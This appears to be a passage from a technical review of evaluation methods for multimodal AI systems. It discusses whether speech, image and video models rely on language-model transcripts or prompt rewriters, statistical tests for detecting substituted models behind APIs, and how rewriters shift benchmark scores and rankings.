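Ultravox behaved much like its matched pipeline. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, agreement between the two (kappa) was 0.93. Two unrelated systems with 85% accuracy would reach about 0.64 if the topics were equally common and mistakes were random. When Ultravox and the pipeline were both wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these joint errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the reasoning. For example, both systems filed technology-company stories under business.

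Some shared mistakes came from misrecognized speech. In a CommonsenseQA question about a "mountie" at a subway, both systems recognized the word as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and they answered New York City instead of Toronto.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, Ultravox also agreed less with a pipeline built on a different language model (kappa = 0.65) than with a matched pipeline built on Ultravox's own language model (kappa = 0.78). An evaluator with only the first figure would have attributed too much of the disagreement to how Ultravox handles sound. Accuracy did not differ significantly between Ultravox and the matched pipeline (McNemar's test, p = 0.29).

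Billa calls Ultravox "near-indistinguishable" from its pipeline, which is a little strong for CommonsenseQA. Ultravox and its pipeline had a kappa of 0.78 on that benchmark, well below the 0.96 for two pipelines with the same language model but different versions of Whisper. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, Ultravox's kappa with its pipeline was 0.75.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched pipeline, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85 on the text-sufficient tasks. On SST-2, matching the backbone lowered kappa from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes sentiment differently from a pipeline. Alternatively, training on audio may have changed the language model inside Qwen2-Audio so much that the original Qwen2-7B was no longer a close match.

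Working differently from the pipeline did not make Qwen2-Audio better at detecting sarcasm. On one test, the two agreed little more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.05), and Qwen2-Audio's accuracy was 52.8%, barely above guessing.

These results come mostly from clean, synthetic speech. With loud background chatter, the Whisper pipelines lost 0.5% to 4.2% of their accuracy, while the speech models lost 3.9% to 12.7% on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA. Two systems that give the same answers under easy conditions may therefore give different answers under harder ones.

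### Removing text from inside a speech model

Matching answers can't show directly that Ultravox builds an internal transcript, so Billa also examined its internal states. Billa used the logit lens to read the most probable tokens at a late layer, then gave them to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On AG News, the copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94, although only about a third of the decoded tokens appeared in the real transcript. A few keywords are often enough to identify a topic. Kappa was only 0.25 on CommonsenseQA and 0.14 on SST-2.

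Billa then tested whether the models need this text. The test used LEACE, a method that removes the directions in a model's internal states from which a linear predictor can recover a chosen property. Billa applied it at nine layers, both while the model processed the question and while it wrote the answer. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy.

| Removed property | Directions removed | AG News (%) | SST-2 (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
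|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 |
| First word of the speech | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Characters in order | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 |
| *Guessing, for comparison* | – | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Removing 159 directions linked to text reduced accuracy to almost zero, whereas removing 159 random directions reduced it much less. Qwen2-Audio showed the same pattern. Billa takes this as evidence that both models need internal text to answer.

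But losing only the content of the question wouldn't explain a score of 0% on AG News, because the model could still guess and get about 25%. The 0% suggests that it stopped giving valid answers. The method altered the states in which the model wrote its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce any text. Removing pitch and loudness also lowered scores on tasks that shouldn't require either. The matching wrong answers are therefore better evidence that Ultravox works like a pipeline than the erasure results are.

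### Can the method work for images and video?

An evaluator could ask an image system's language model each question in text and check whether the system's picture shows the same answer. If the language model wrongly gives 17 × 16 as 262 and the picture also shows 262, the language model probably supplied the number. Coincidence is less likely here than on AG News, because there are far more possible wrong numbers than wrong topics. But strong language models make few mistakes on simple arithmetic, so the evaluator would need harder questions.

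An image generator can garble a correct answer, which adds a source of disagreement that Billa's speech models, which reply in text, did not have. If the generator correctly draws 80% of the answers it receives, its pictures will disagree with the language model on about a fifth of the items, even when the language model supplied every answer. A render test can show how much disagreement to expect.

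The larger obstacle is that the backbone is often unknown. Billa could not build a matched pipeline for Gemini 2.0 Flash because it is available only as an online service. Gemini beat the strongest pipeline on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, but without its backbone for comparison, it is unclear whether the advantage came from using the audio directly or from a better language model. For an image system, low agreement with the wrong language model would be weak evidence that the generator solved the tasks itself.

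*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on image systems. It uses 646 questions that a system can answer either in text or with a picture, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." The paper reports how often each system was right in text, in pictures and in both. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures for the reasoning questions. They show how often both answers would be right if success in text and success in pictures were unrelated, and the kappa for agreement between the two on right and wrong answers.

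| System | Text right (%) | Picture right (%) | Both right (%) | Both right if unrelated (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 40.9 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 61.3 | 30.5 | 12.8 | 18.7 | −0.22 |
| BAGEL | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.03 |

For GPT-Image-1, 91% of the correct pictures were on questions that GPT5-mini also got right in text. This is consistent with a language model supplying the answers, but also with some questions being easier for both language models and generators. The comparison is also not properly matched, because GPT5-mini may not be the language model that works with GPT-Image-1.

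Gemini's kappa is negative, meaning that its pictures were right more often on questions it got wrong in text than on questions it got right. The opposite should have happened if the same language model had supplied both answers. But the published figures may not be reliable enough to support much argument. For another model, UniPic2, Wang and colleagues report that both answers were right on 7.9% of the reasoning questions but that the picture was right on only 3.9%, which is impossible.

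They also graded each answer only as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether a picture and a text answer contained the same mistake. Recording the answers as well would make that comparison possible, and it was the most revealing one for Ultravox.

Text answers can also help explain why a picture is wrong. Niu and colleagues note that a unified model may lack a fact, fail to reason from facts it has, or fail to pass the answer from its text module to its generation module. A correct text answer makes the first two explanations unlikely. BAGEL was right in text but wrong in the picture on about 33% of the reasoning questions in the table, so many of its picture errors probably came from failures to pass on the answer or draw it.

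Developers can run stricter comparisons because they can retrain a system's parts. To test whether structured prompts help, Chen and colleagues trained the same generator and prompt-writing model twice, on the same images and for the same number of steps. The only difference was that one version used structured prompts and the other used ordinary prose. The structured version scored higher. The same method could compare language models of different strength with everything else fixed, but outside evaluators can't retrain a commercial system.

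In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed a different question, whether learning to generate images helps a model understand them. They compared each unified image model's text answers with those of the model it was built on. The unified models generally did worse, and models built on the same base tended to do well and badly on the same kinds of task. A base model can therefore leave a recognisable pattern in the results of systems built on it. They left systems that call a separate image tool, such as GPT-4o, out of this comparison because most are closed and have no base model to compare them with.

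## What can be inferred about a closed system that has no switch?

The three image editors that scored highest in Chu and colleagues' test with printed cards always run a language model, so nobody outside the companies can measure how they would perform without it.

| System | Copy (%) | Instruction (%) | Context (%) | Visual (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Factual, two sets (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
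| GPT-Image-2.5 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 95 and 98 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 100 | 88 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 93 and 92 | 94.1 |
| Nano-Banana-2.1 | 93 | 88 | 77 | 98 | 98 | 93 and 97 | 92.0 |

The results by task don't show which part of a closed system did the reasoning. In two of Alibaba's systems, poor copying suggested that a language model was reading the card. GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image copied every string correctly, but that doesn't rule out a language model doing the reading, because the open editor FLUX.3-klein copied 97% of the strings with its rewriter on and none with it off.

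Chu and colleagues conclude that the three closed systems depend on a text reasoning step. They base this on the vendors' documentation, a study of GPT-4o's pictures, and their own experiments with other systems. Their firmest claim, that nearly every correct answer first appeared as text, covers only systems whose inner workings they could inspect.

### What vendors say and what they return

A vendor's statement can establish that a language model works on the request. OpenAI states that the chat model revises the prompt when it calls the image tool, and Google states that its Gemini image models always think. These statements are good evidence because the companies have little reason to invent such a step.

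A vendor's statement that its system uses a language model is much weaker evidence of what that model did on a particular card than of its presence. Revising a prompt could mean adding the answer or only describing the lighting. The statement may also cover just one way of using the system. OpenAI's does not cover direct requests to the image model, and Chu and colleagues don't specify which route they used for GPT-Image-2.5. A system may still use a language model even if the vendor doesn't mention one, as the uncertainty over Sora 2 shows.

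A returned prompt is more informative because an evaluator can search it for the answer. The cards would suit this search well because their fixed instruction does not contain the question. If "Madrid" appears in the revised prompt, a model must have read the card and found the answer before drawing began. Chu and colleagues report no such search for GPT-Image-2.5.

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 cards and finds the answer in 285 of the returned prompts. Of the pictures made from those 285 prompts, 282 are correct, as are 6 of the other 15. In those 282 cases the language model supplied the answer, but the generator might have drawn a correct picture without it. To find out, the evaluator would have to delete the answer from the prompt and run it again, and the language model might put the answer back.

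The 6 are harder to interpret. The generator may have solved them, or the search may have missed an answer written in another form, such as "the number after 101". The answer could also have reached the generator in an image, since the tool accepts images as well as text, or come from a second language model inside the image service. OpenAI does not promise that the `revised_prompt` field holds everything the image model receives. Finding the answer in a returned prompt is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find it.

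Partial disclosure can also bias the sample of rewritten prompts an evaluator sees. Google Cloud returns Imagen's rewritten prompts only for short requests. Short questions are often easier, so the rewriter may supply the answer more often in these prompts than in the hidden ones.

### Analogy with open systems

Chu and colleagues could test fifteen systems without a rewriter or thinking mode. Thirteen scored zero, the video generator MiniMax-H3 scored 1.4%, and SenseNova scored 18.7%, almost entirely by copying. If the generators in the three closed systems could solve the cards alone, they would be unlike every other generator in the comparison.

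An analogy is more convincing between systems with similar designs. SenseNova is probably the best match for the Gemini models, since it is a unified model that thinks in text, and its 96.0% with thinking on is close to their scores. But two systems can reach similar totals in different ways. The fifteen generators are also not a random sample, and the closed ones may be larger or have had different training. The small models that Chu and colleagues trained without any text input also learned to do sums, so at least some generators can calculate.

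The analogy makes it likely that a language model supplied most of the closed systems' answers, but it can't show how the generators would score without one. A generator that could solve 20% of the cards alone would fit the published results about as well as one that could solve none. If adding an external rewriter improves a system's score only slightly, that is another possible sign that the system already has one built in.

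### Traces in the pictures

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to infer from GPT-4o's pictures what kind of decoder produced the final pixels. Chu and colleagues cite this study, *GPT-ImgEval*. One candidate starts with a small, blurry picture and predicts sharper versions at larger sizes. In the other, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces an intermediate representation that a diffusion model turns into a picture.

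Yan and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures with each kind of decoder from the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They used scripts to collect GPT-4o's pictures from the website because OpenAI had no public API for its image generation at the time. The classifier consistently labelled those pictures as diffusion-based. Yan and colleagues call this strong evidence for a diffusion decoder, but they do not report what share of the pictures received that label.

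That conclusion is plausible, but the method has weaknesses. A classifier with two labels has to choose one of them even for a design it has never seen. It may also have learned differences between two particular generators that are unrelated to the type of decoder. Yan and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4o enlarges and sharpens its pictures, which could change the traces that the classifier uses. Their evidence for this is inconsistent. They write that a detector of enlargement artefacts recognised 99% of GPT-4o's pictures, but their table gives 78.25%.

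Their one other clue is a picture published by OpenAI, which includes a small diagram leading from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion model to pixels. They acknowledge that they had no access to the architecture and propose four possible versions. *VTBench* (2025), a benchmark for another part of image generators, also treats the diffusion decoder as suggested rather than confirmed, and describes GPT-4o's precise architecture as undisclosed.

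The study's main limitation for questions about reasoning is that its classifier compared only decoders. Chu and colleagues cite the study as evidence for a language model followed by an image decoder, but the classifier did not test for the language model. Even if we knew for certain which decoder was used, we would not know whether the text it worked from already contained the answer. The study also examined GPT-4o as it was in April 2025, not GPT-Image-2.5.

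Mistakes in a picture's content are more useful here because an evaluator can check whether a language model makes the same mistakes in text.

### Tests for a substituted model

Companies that host language models can replace them with cheaper or altered versions without telling users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that this invalidates benchmarks run through such services. Several research groups have developed statistical tests to detect these substitutions.

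Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test. Answers vary even when the two models are identical. The test therefore asks whether answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do. It uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

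Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two from the service, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. In the version that worked best, k is based on the number of positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, two from the service also match in 12, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service in only 8. Without rescaling, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the MMD.

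With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one or two would have failed by chance.

Later work has made such tests cheaper and broader. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters the output. It reports accuracy similar to that of methods that need more access, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best output-only method. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 language models and also estimates what share of requests a service sends to a substitute. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied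 Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers, one of which sold access to a "GPT-5" whose answers differed measurably from the official model's. It cautions that passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

All of these tests detect differences between models, but they don't show where an answer came from. If a language model does all of an image system's arithmetic this month and next, the tests will correctly find no change. If the vendor replaces either the language model or the generator, the tests may detect a change but won't show which part was replaced.

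#### Tests for image systems

Among related tests for image generators, the one in *PromptLA* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is closest to Gao and colleagues' approach. It compares the distribution of visual features in pictures from the original model with that in pictures from a suspect one. On four open models, it distinguished altered from unaltered versions with an average AUC above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method requires access to the original model.

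In *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that lie between two concepts for one particular model. Given such a prompt, that model might draw a corgi on some attempts and a bagel on others, while other models draw the same thing every time. They tested the method on five open models.

*VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts to which one model responds differently from all the others. It identified DALL-E 3, a commercial system, with 92.4% accuracy. Since OpenAI placed a language model in front of DALL-E 3, the test may have identified the combination of rewriter and generator rather than the generator alone. Prompts of this kind depend on exact wording, so a new rewriter that paraphrased them could make an unchanged generator look like a different model.

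None of these tests covers video, and there does not seem to be a published equivalent for commercial video systems.

### When the language model changes but the generator's name does not

Developers who use OpenAI's image tool specify two models. In OpenAI's sample code, the chat model is gpt-6-astra and the image model is gpt-image-2.5-sunburst. Either can change without the other, so a score reported only for "GPT-Image-2.5" does not fully identify the system tested.

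If the chat model can be changed while the image model stays the same, an evaluator can partly make up for the missing switch by running the same items with a weaker chat model. A large drop in the score would show that the chat model matters, but a small drop would be hard to interpret, because even a weak chat model may know the facts an item requires, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

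When the rewriter or thinking step is built in, the vendor chooses the language model and may replace it without announcing the change. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that undisclosed changes weaken the link between a published evaluation and the system in use. There seem to be no measurements of how often the language models behind image tools change, but researchers have monitored text services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 of them hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them (about 15%). Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

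Two scores from the same closed image system may therefore not be comparable, even if the generator has kept its name. A stable score also does not prove that the system is unchanged. GPT-Image-2.5 is only two points short of a perfect score on the cards, so switching to a much better language model would barely change its score.

If a service returns its rewritten prompts, an evaluator could monitor them with the tests designed for text. If the same requests started producing different prompts, that would suggest a new language model or new instructions for it. If the pictures changed but the prompts stayed the same, the image generator would be the more likely cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a statistic suited to continuous monitoring, which lets the evaluator check results as they come in instead of fixing the sample size in advance.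 The paper covers text services, and none of the studies above has applied this approach to an image tool's rewritten prompts.

### What an evaluator can claim at each level of access

| Access | Strongest statement | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | The product solved this share of the items on this date with these settings. If strong language models fail at the task, the generator probably solved some of it. | Which part solved the items that a language model can also solve |
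| Rewritten prompt visible | The language model had already supplied the answer for this share of the correct pictures. | Whether the generator needed the answer, and whether it received anything else |
| Switch available | The rewriter raised this generator's score by this much on the same items. | How much of the gain came from the answer and how much from rephrasing |
| Weights open | This generator solved this share of the items when no text contained the answer, and drew this share of the answers it was given. | Whether other prompts or more training would help, and whether the vendor's hosted version behaves the same way |

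These levels do not always build on each other. Alibaba, for example, provides a switch but does not return the rewritten prompt. Besides comparing results with the rewriter on and off, evaluators can turn it off and write their own detailed prompts, once with the answer and once without. That would show whether the generator can draw an answer it is given and whether it needs to be given one, but not what Alibaba's rewriter had written.

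If a system's weights are open, an evaluator can record all the text that passes between its parts. But the text encoder may still be a language model, so finding that none of this text contained the answer doesn't show that no language model was involved.

GPT-Image-2.5 is on the second level when a chat model calls it through OpenAI's tool, so an evaluator could measure how often the prompts the image model receives contain the answer. For the two Gemini models, the safest statement is that the products answered 94.1% and 92.0% of the cards correctly, probably doing most of the reasoning in text. No one outside Google can measure the generator's contribution.

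## How far do rewriters move scores on image and video benchmarks?

Each printed card had one correct written answer, which a rewriter could supply in a word or two. Benchmarks that rank image and video generators more often require whole scenes, which are graded on several criteria. Rewriters affect those scores too. In the studies below, good rewriters mostly added 2 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, which was sometimes enough to change the systems' ranking.

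### Prompts that leave something to work out

*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image systems on 800 prompts that imply more than they state. One prompt asks for the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which was Dolly the sheep. Another asks for an iron ball on a trampoline, which should sag under the weight. Others use idioms such as "break the ice" or ask for designs that contain text, such as posters. A language model wrote questions about what each picture should show, and a second model used them to grade the pictures.

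The team then repeated the test on the same generators with prompts rewritten by GPT-4o, which reasoned about each original prompt and turned it into an explicit description of the picture. The table shows accuracy scores for eight of the systems.

| System | Writes out reasoning first? | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-I1 | No | 57.0 | 71.5 | 14.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 49.3 | 71.6 | 22.3 |
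| FLUX.1-dev | No | 47.0 | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Playground v2.5 | No | 45.4 | 55.8 | 10.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | No | 36.5 | 62.1 | 25.6 |
| BAGEL | Yes, with the original prompts only | 49.7 | 66.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Yes | 64.8 | 73.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Not disclosed | 78.7 | 81.1 | 2.4 |

(The paper prints BAGEL's gain as 31.5, but its own scores give 17.0.)

Much of the gain probably came from the rewriter supplying the answer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gained 32.1 points on idioms and 31.1 on prompts like the one about Dolly, where the rewritten prompt can state the meaning or the name. It gained only 10.2 points on designs with text and 6.3 on image quality. But Sun and colleagues did not test the rewritten prompts with the answers deleted, so the share of the gain that came from rephrasing is unknown.

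Having the same language model interpret and rewrite the prompts for every system also brought their scores closer together. GPT-Image-1's lead over the best open model fell from 21.7 points with the original prompts to 9.5 with the rewritten ones.

### Is a small gain a sign of a hidden layer?

GPT-Image-1 gained only 2.4 points, possibly because it already processed the prompt with a language model, so adding GPT-4o made little difference.

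The earlier accuracy formula, S = L·r + (1 − L)·g, shows what else could produce a small gain. Suppose that an outside rewriter finds the answer for a share L′ of the tasks, and that its answers replace those of any language model inside the system. If r and g stay the same, the gain is

S′ − S = (L′ − L)·(r − g)

The gain is small when L is close to L′, meaning the system already contains a language model about as good as the outside one. It is also small when r is close to g, meaning the generator does about as well without the answer as with it. This can happen because the generator already draws the right image from the original prompt, or because it can't draw the answer even when the prompt states it. T2I-ReasonBench awards partial credit, so the formula is only a guide to its scores.

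Among systems whose designs are better known, the size of the gain seems to be an unreliable sign of whether a system already reasons before it draws. Gemini 2.0 visibly writes out its reasoning before it draws, and it still gained 9.1 points. BAGEL gained 17.0 points when GPT-4o took over the reasoning, even though BAGEL's own thinking mode was on for the original prompts. Playground v2.5 has no reasoning step and gained only 10.4 points. It gained just 2.0 points on designs with text, probably because it is bad at drawing text.

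A ceiling on scores could also explain GPT-Image-1's smaller gain. The practical ceiling is below 100 because generators make drawing mistakes and the judge makes grading mistakes. If it is around 81, GPT-Image-1 had almost nothing left to gain. Closeness to 100 is not enough to explain the difference, because GPT-Image-1 gained only 11% of the 21.3 points between its score and 100, whereas Gemini 2.0 gained 26% of its remaining points and HiDream-I1 34%.

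An image model may also gain less from rewriting because its text encoder already understands more of the prompt, even if no model writes out an answer. HiDream-I1, which uses the language model Llama 3 as one of its text encoders, scored higher than the other diffusion models on the original prompts and gained less from rewriting than the FLUX and Stable Diffusion models.

GPT-Image-1's results also varied by category. It gained 5.9 points on prompts about particular people, places and things and 6.1 on science prompts, where Gemini 2.0 gained 5.4, but it lost 3.9 on designs with text, which lowered its average. Sun and colleagues compared the pictures and concluded that the detailed prompts had limited the system's freedom to invent content.

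A small gain from an outside rewriter is therefore weak evidence of a hidden language model. OpenAI's statement that its chat model revises prompts is much better evidence for the tool it describes. A large gain doesn't rule out a hidden language model, which may just be weaker than the outside rewriter or describe the picture less explicitly.

### One generator with nine rewriters

In *Qwen-Image-PE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the rewriter, keeping the same generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, and the same random seed for each request. They scored the pictures on Qwen-Image-Bench, which grades quality, aesthetics, match to the request, realism and creativity.

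| Rewriter | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (original request) | 54.36 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-7B | 55.96 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-32B | 57.13 |
| ERNIE-Image-PE | 58.70 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.59 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein PE | 59.90 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.10 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-9B | 60.28 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-397B | 62.17 |

The best rewriter added 7.81 points to Qwen-Image-2.1's score. Zhang and colleagues also list eight other image systems, with scores from 50.81 for HunyuanImage 3.0 to 64.69 for GPT Image 2. Ranked among them, Qwen-Image-2.1 would come eighth of nine with the original requests and second with the best rewriter, ahead of both Nano Banana models.

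Most of this improvement has little to do with solving problems. The creativity score rose by 16.42 points and the aesthetics score by 10.03, while the quality score rose by only 2.86. Zhang and colleagues trained their rewriter to choose the lighting, composition, layout and detail when users don't specify them. Crediting the generator with these choices is the same kind of mistake as crediting it with a sum, although these choices have no single correct answer to look for in the prompt.

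Expert annotators who compared 500 pairs of pictures also favored the best rewriter. The share who preferred its version was 35 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the version from the original request, so the higher score is not just a quirk of the automatic judge.

Rewriting can also lower scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained one rewriter on captions with very little information, the generator scored 44.65, almost ten points lower than with no rewriter. A rewriter built on a small model with 2 billion parameters also lowered the score, to 49.56. The same generator's score ranged from 44.65 to 62.17, depending on who or what wrote its prompts.

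### Separating the prompt writer from the generator

Chen and colleagues treat the prompt format as the interface between the language model and the generator. In their GenEval++ experiment, described earlier, they kept the format and the generator fixed to measure the language model's contribution.

In another experiment, the researchers tested the generator's side. Gemini 3 Pro wrote one structured prompt for each request, with separate fields for details such as each object's position and appearance. The researchers then made five shorter versions by deleting fields. For each of the six versions, they trained a separate copy of BAGEL on prompts with the same fields. The score on GenEval2, which tests how well pictures combine the requested objects and properties, rose from 46.8 with the fewest fields to 57.7 with all of them. The language model and its plan for each scene stayed the same,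 but the longer prompts included more of that plan. The increase therefore reflects both better training and more information in the prompts.

Their final system might have scored higher only because it had more training. They addressed this separate concern with a matched control, a version retrained with ordinary prose instead of structured prompts.

| System built on Qwen-Image | GenEval2 | CoReBench |
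|---|---|---|
| Official rewriter | 52.8 | 74.7 |
| Retrained with prose prompts | 56.2 | 76.1 |
| Retrained with structured prompts | 72.5 | 85.2 |

On CoReBench, which tests composition and reasoning, retraining with prose raised the official system's score by 1.4 points, and the structured format added another 9.1. Extra training alone therefore explains little of the improvement. But both retrained versions used the same base language model, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of either score came from that model. The experiment with the fixed generator is better evidence of the language model's contribution.

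Chen and colleagues also provide evidence that language models affect scores on some benchmarks much more than on others. BAGEL's thinking mode raised its score from 0.52 to 0.70 on WISE, which tests world knowledge, but only from 0.82 to 0.88 on GenEval, which checks simple things such as the number and colour of objects. Training the prompt writer in their own system raised the score only from 89.42 to 90.71 on DPG-Bench, which has long, detailed prompts. Its prompts already specify most of the picture, so a rewriter has less to add.

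### Video systems that receive the expected outcome

*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten video systems on 622 tasks in which events should follow a rule. For example, if someone drops sodium into a phenolphthalein solution, the liquid should bubble and turn red. OpenAI's language model o3 graded each video from 0 to 100 on how well it followed the rule.

For Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, the team also had o3 write enhanced prompts. It gave o3 an explanation of the expected outcome and had it include that outcome in the prompt, so o3 didn't have to work out the answer itself.

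| Category | Veo 3.1, original | Veo 3.1, enhanced | Sora 2, original | Sora 2, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 50.97 | 62.62 | 47.09 | 55.45 |
| Changes to a given image | 48.94 | 52.61 | 28.50 | 36.06 |
| Meaning of words and idioms | 67.57 | 72.19 | 53.69 | 63.37 |
| Invented rules | 46.79 | 58.12 | 41.35 | 63.35 |
| Human customs and behaviour | 61.23 | 67.40 | 56.78 | 65.15 |

Enhanced prompts raised scores by 3.67 to 22.00 points. On tasks with invented rules, such as a world where lying makes a person's nose grow, Veo 3.1 scored highest with the original prompts and Sora 2 scored highest with the enhanced ones.

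Sora 2 gained more than Veo 3.1 in every category except science, where Veo 3.1 gained 11.65 points (the paper prints 9.65). Judging by its answers to text questions, Sora 2 probably has a language model of its own. If so, that model often failed to put the expected outcome into the prompt, or at least to describe it as clearly as o3 did. This is another reason not to conclude from a large gain that a system has no hidden language model.

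The scores with enhanced prompts may be more informative than the gains. Even when the prompt described what should happen, Veo 3.1 scored at most 72.19 and Sora 2 at most 65.15. Since the systems no longer had to work out the outcome, the remaining failures are better evidence of trouble with animating a described event than of poor reasoning. He and colleagues instead take them as a sign that video models still fall short in reasoning.

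In this experiment, the same model wrote the enhanced prompts and graded the videos, so it may have favoured videos that showed what it had described. Its grades for rule-following matched those of human annotators on 82% of the questions, but agreement was not measured separately for the enhanced prompts. A rewriter inside Veo or Sora may also have changed the enhanced prompts before the generator received them.

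Enhancement also lowered some scores. On tasks about emotions, the average over all four grading criteria fell from 69.21 to 59.54 for Veo 3.1 and from 63.60 to 55.57 for Sora 2.

### When rewriting makes a comparison fairer

There are also reasons to use rewriters in benchmarks, because a fixed prompt suits some generators better than others. If one generator needs long descriptions and another handles short requests well, a test with short requests may underrate the first one's ability to draw. The large effects of wording on Veo 3, described earlier, show that this is a real problem.

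In Zhang and colleagues' results, rewriting the requests reversed the ranking of two image generators. FLUX.2-dev scored 50.52 on the original requests and Krea 2 Turbo scored 49.76. With the best rewriter, FLUX.2-dev rose to 54.38 and Krea 2 Turbo to 56.28. Krea 2 Turbo also scored higher with the smaller version of the rewriter. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether someone plans to type short requests directly into the generator or add a good rewriter.

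The comparison becomes misleading when only one side gets help. The next table uses scores from the same paper for two other generators.

| Prompts | Qwen-Image-2.1 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 54.36 | 51.07 | 3.29 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein's own rewriter | 59.90 | 56.36 | 3.54 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-9B | 60.28 | 57.81 | 2.47 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-397B | 62.17 | 59.10 | 3.07 |

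Qwen-Image-2.1 leads FLUX 3 Image Klein by about three points whenever both generators receive prompts from the same source. But if a ranking used the original requests for Qwen-Image-2.1 and the vendor's rewriter for FLUX, FLUX would lead by two points (56.36 to 54.36). Both scores would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that FLUX has the better generator on this benchmark.

A shared rewriter could still favour one generator, for example if its developers tuned it to that generator. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs partly on pictures from Qwen-Image-2.1, but it doesn't seem to favour that model much. The 397B version added 7.81 points for Qwen-Image-2.1, 8.03 for FLUX 3 Image Klein and 3.86 for FLUX.2-dev.

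Rewriting can also invalidate a test of knowledge or reasoning even when every generator gets the same help. Once GPT-4o has replaced "the first mammal cloned from an adult cell" with a description of Dolly the sheep, the test may fairly compare how well the generators draw a sheep, but it no longer compares what they know. Rewriting therefore corrects a bias when the aim is to compare drawing and every generator gets comparable help, but creates one when some entries get more help than others or when the rewriter supplies what the benchmark claims to test.

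### What the published tables disclose

Readers can make these distinctions only if a ranking shows which entries used a rewriter. Among the four papers, only Chen and colleagues group the entries in their comparison table by whether they used prompt enhancement. The table lists GPT-Image-1, Nano Banana and HunyuanImage 3.0 with enhancement, and BAGEL and Qwen-Image both with and without it.

Zhang and colleagues list eight other systems, including GPT Image 2 and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, without saying whether they used a rewriter. This matters especially for Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, because Alibaba turns rewriting on by default. A reader can't tell whether to compare its score of 57.84 with the 54.36 that Qwen-Image-2.1 scored without a rewriter or the 62.17 it scored with one.

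Sun and colleagues used the default settings for all 14 systems, and He and colleagues did the same for their ten, but default settings don't treat all systems equally. A commercial service may rewrite every prompt by default, whereas an open generator that researchers run themselves normally receives the prompt as written. He and colleagues found that closed video systems generally followed rules better than open ones. For example, the closed Wan 2.5 scored 32.17 for following rules and the open Wan2.2-A14B scored 23.58. They suggest that better training data and larger models explain the gap, but rewriters inside the closed systems could also explain part of it. Wan 2.5 answered almost no text questions when Tong and colleagues turned off its rewriter.

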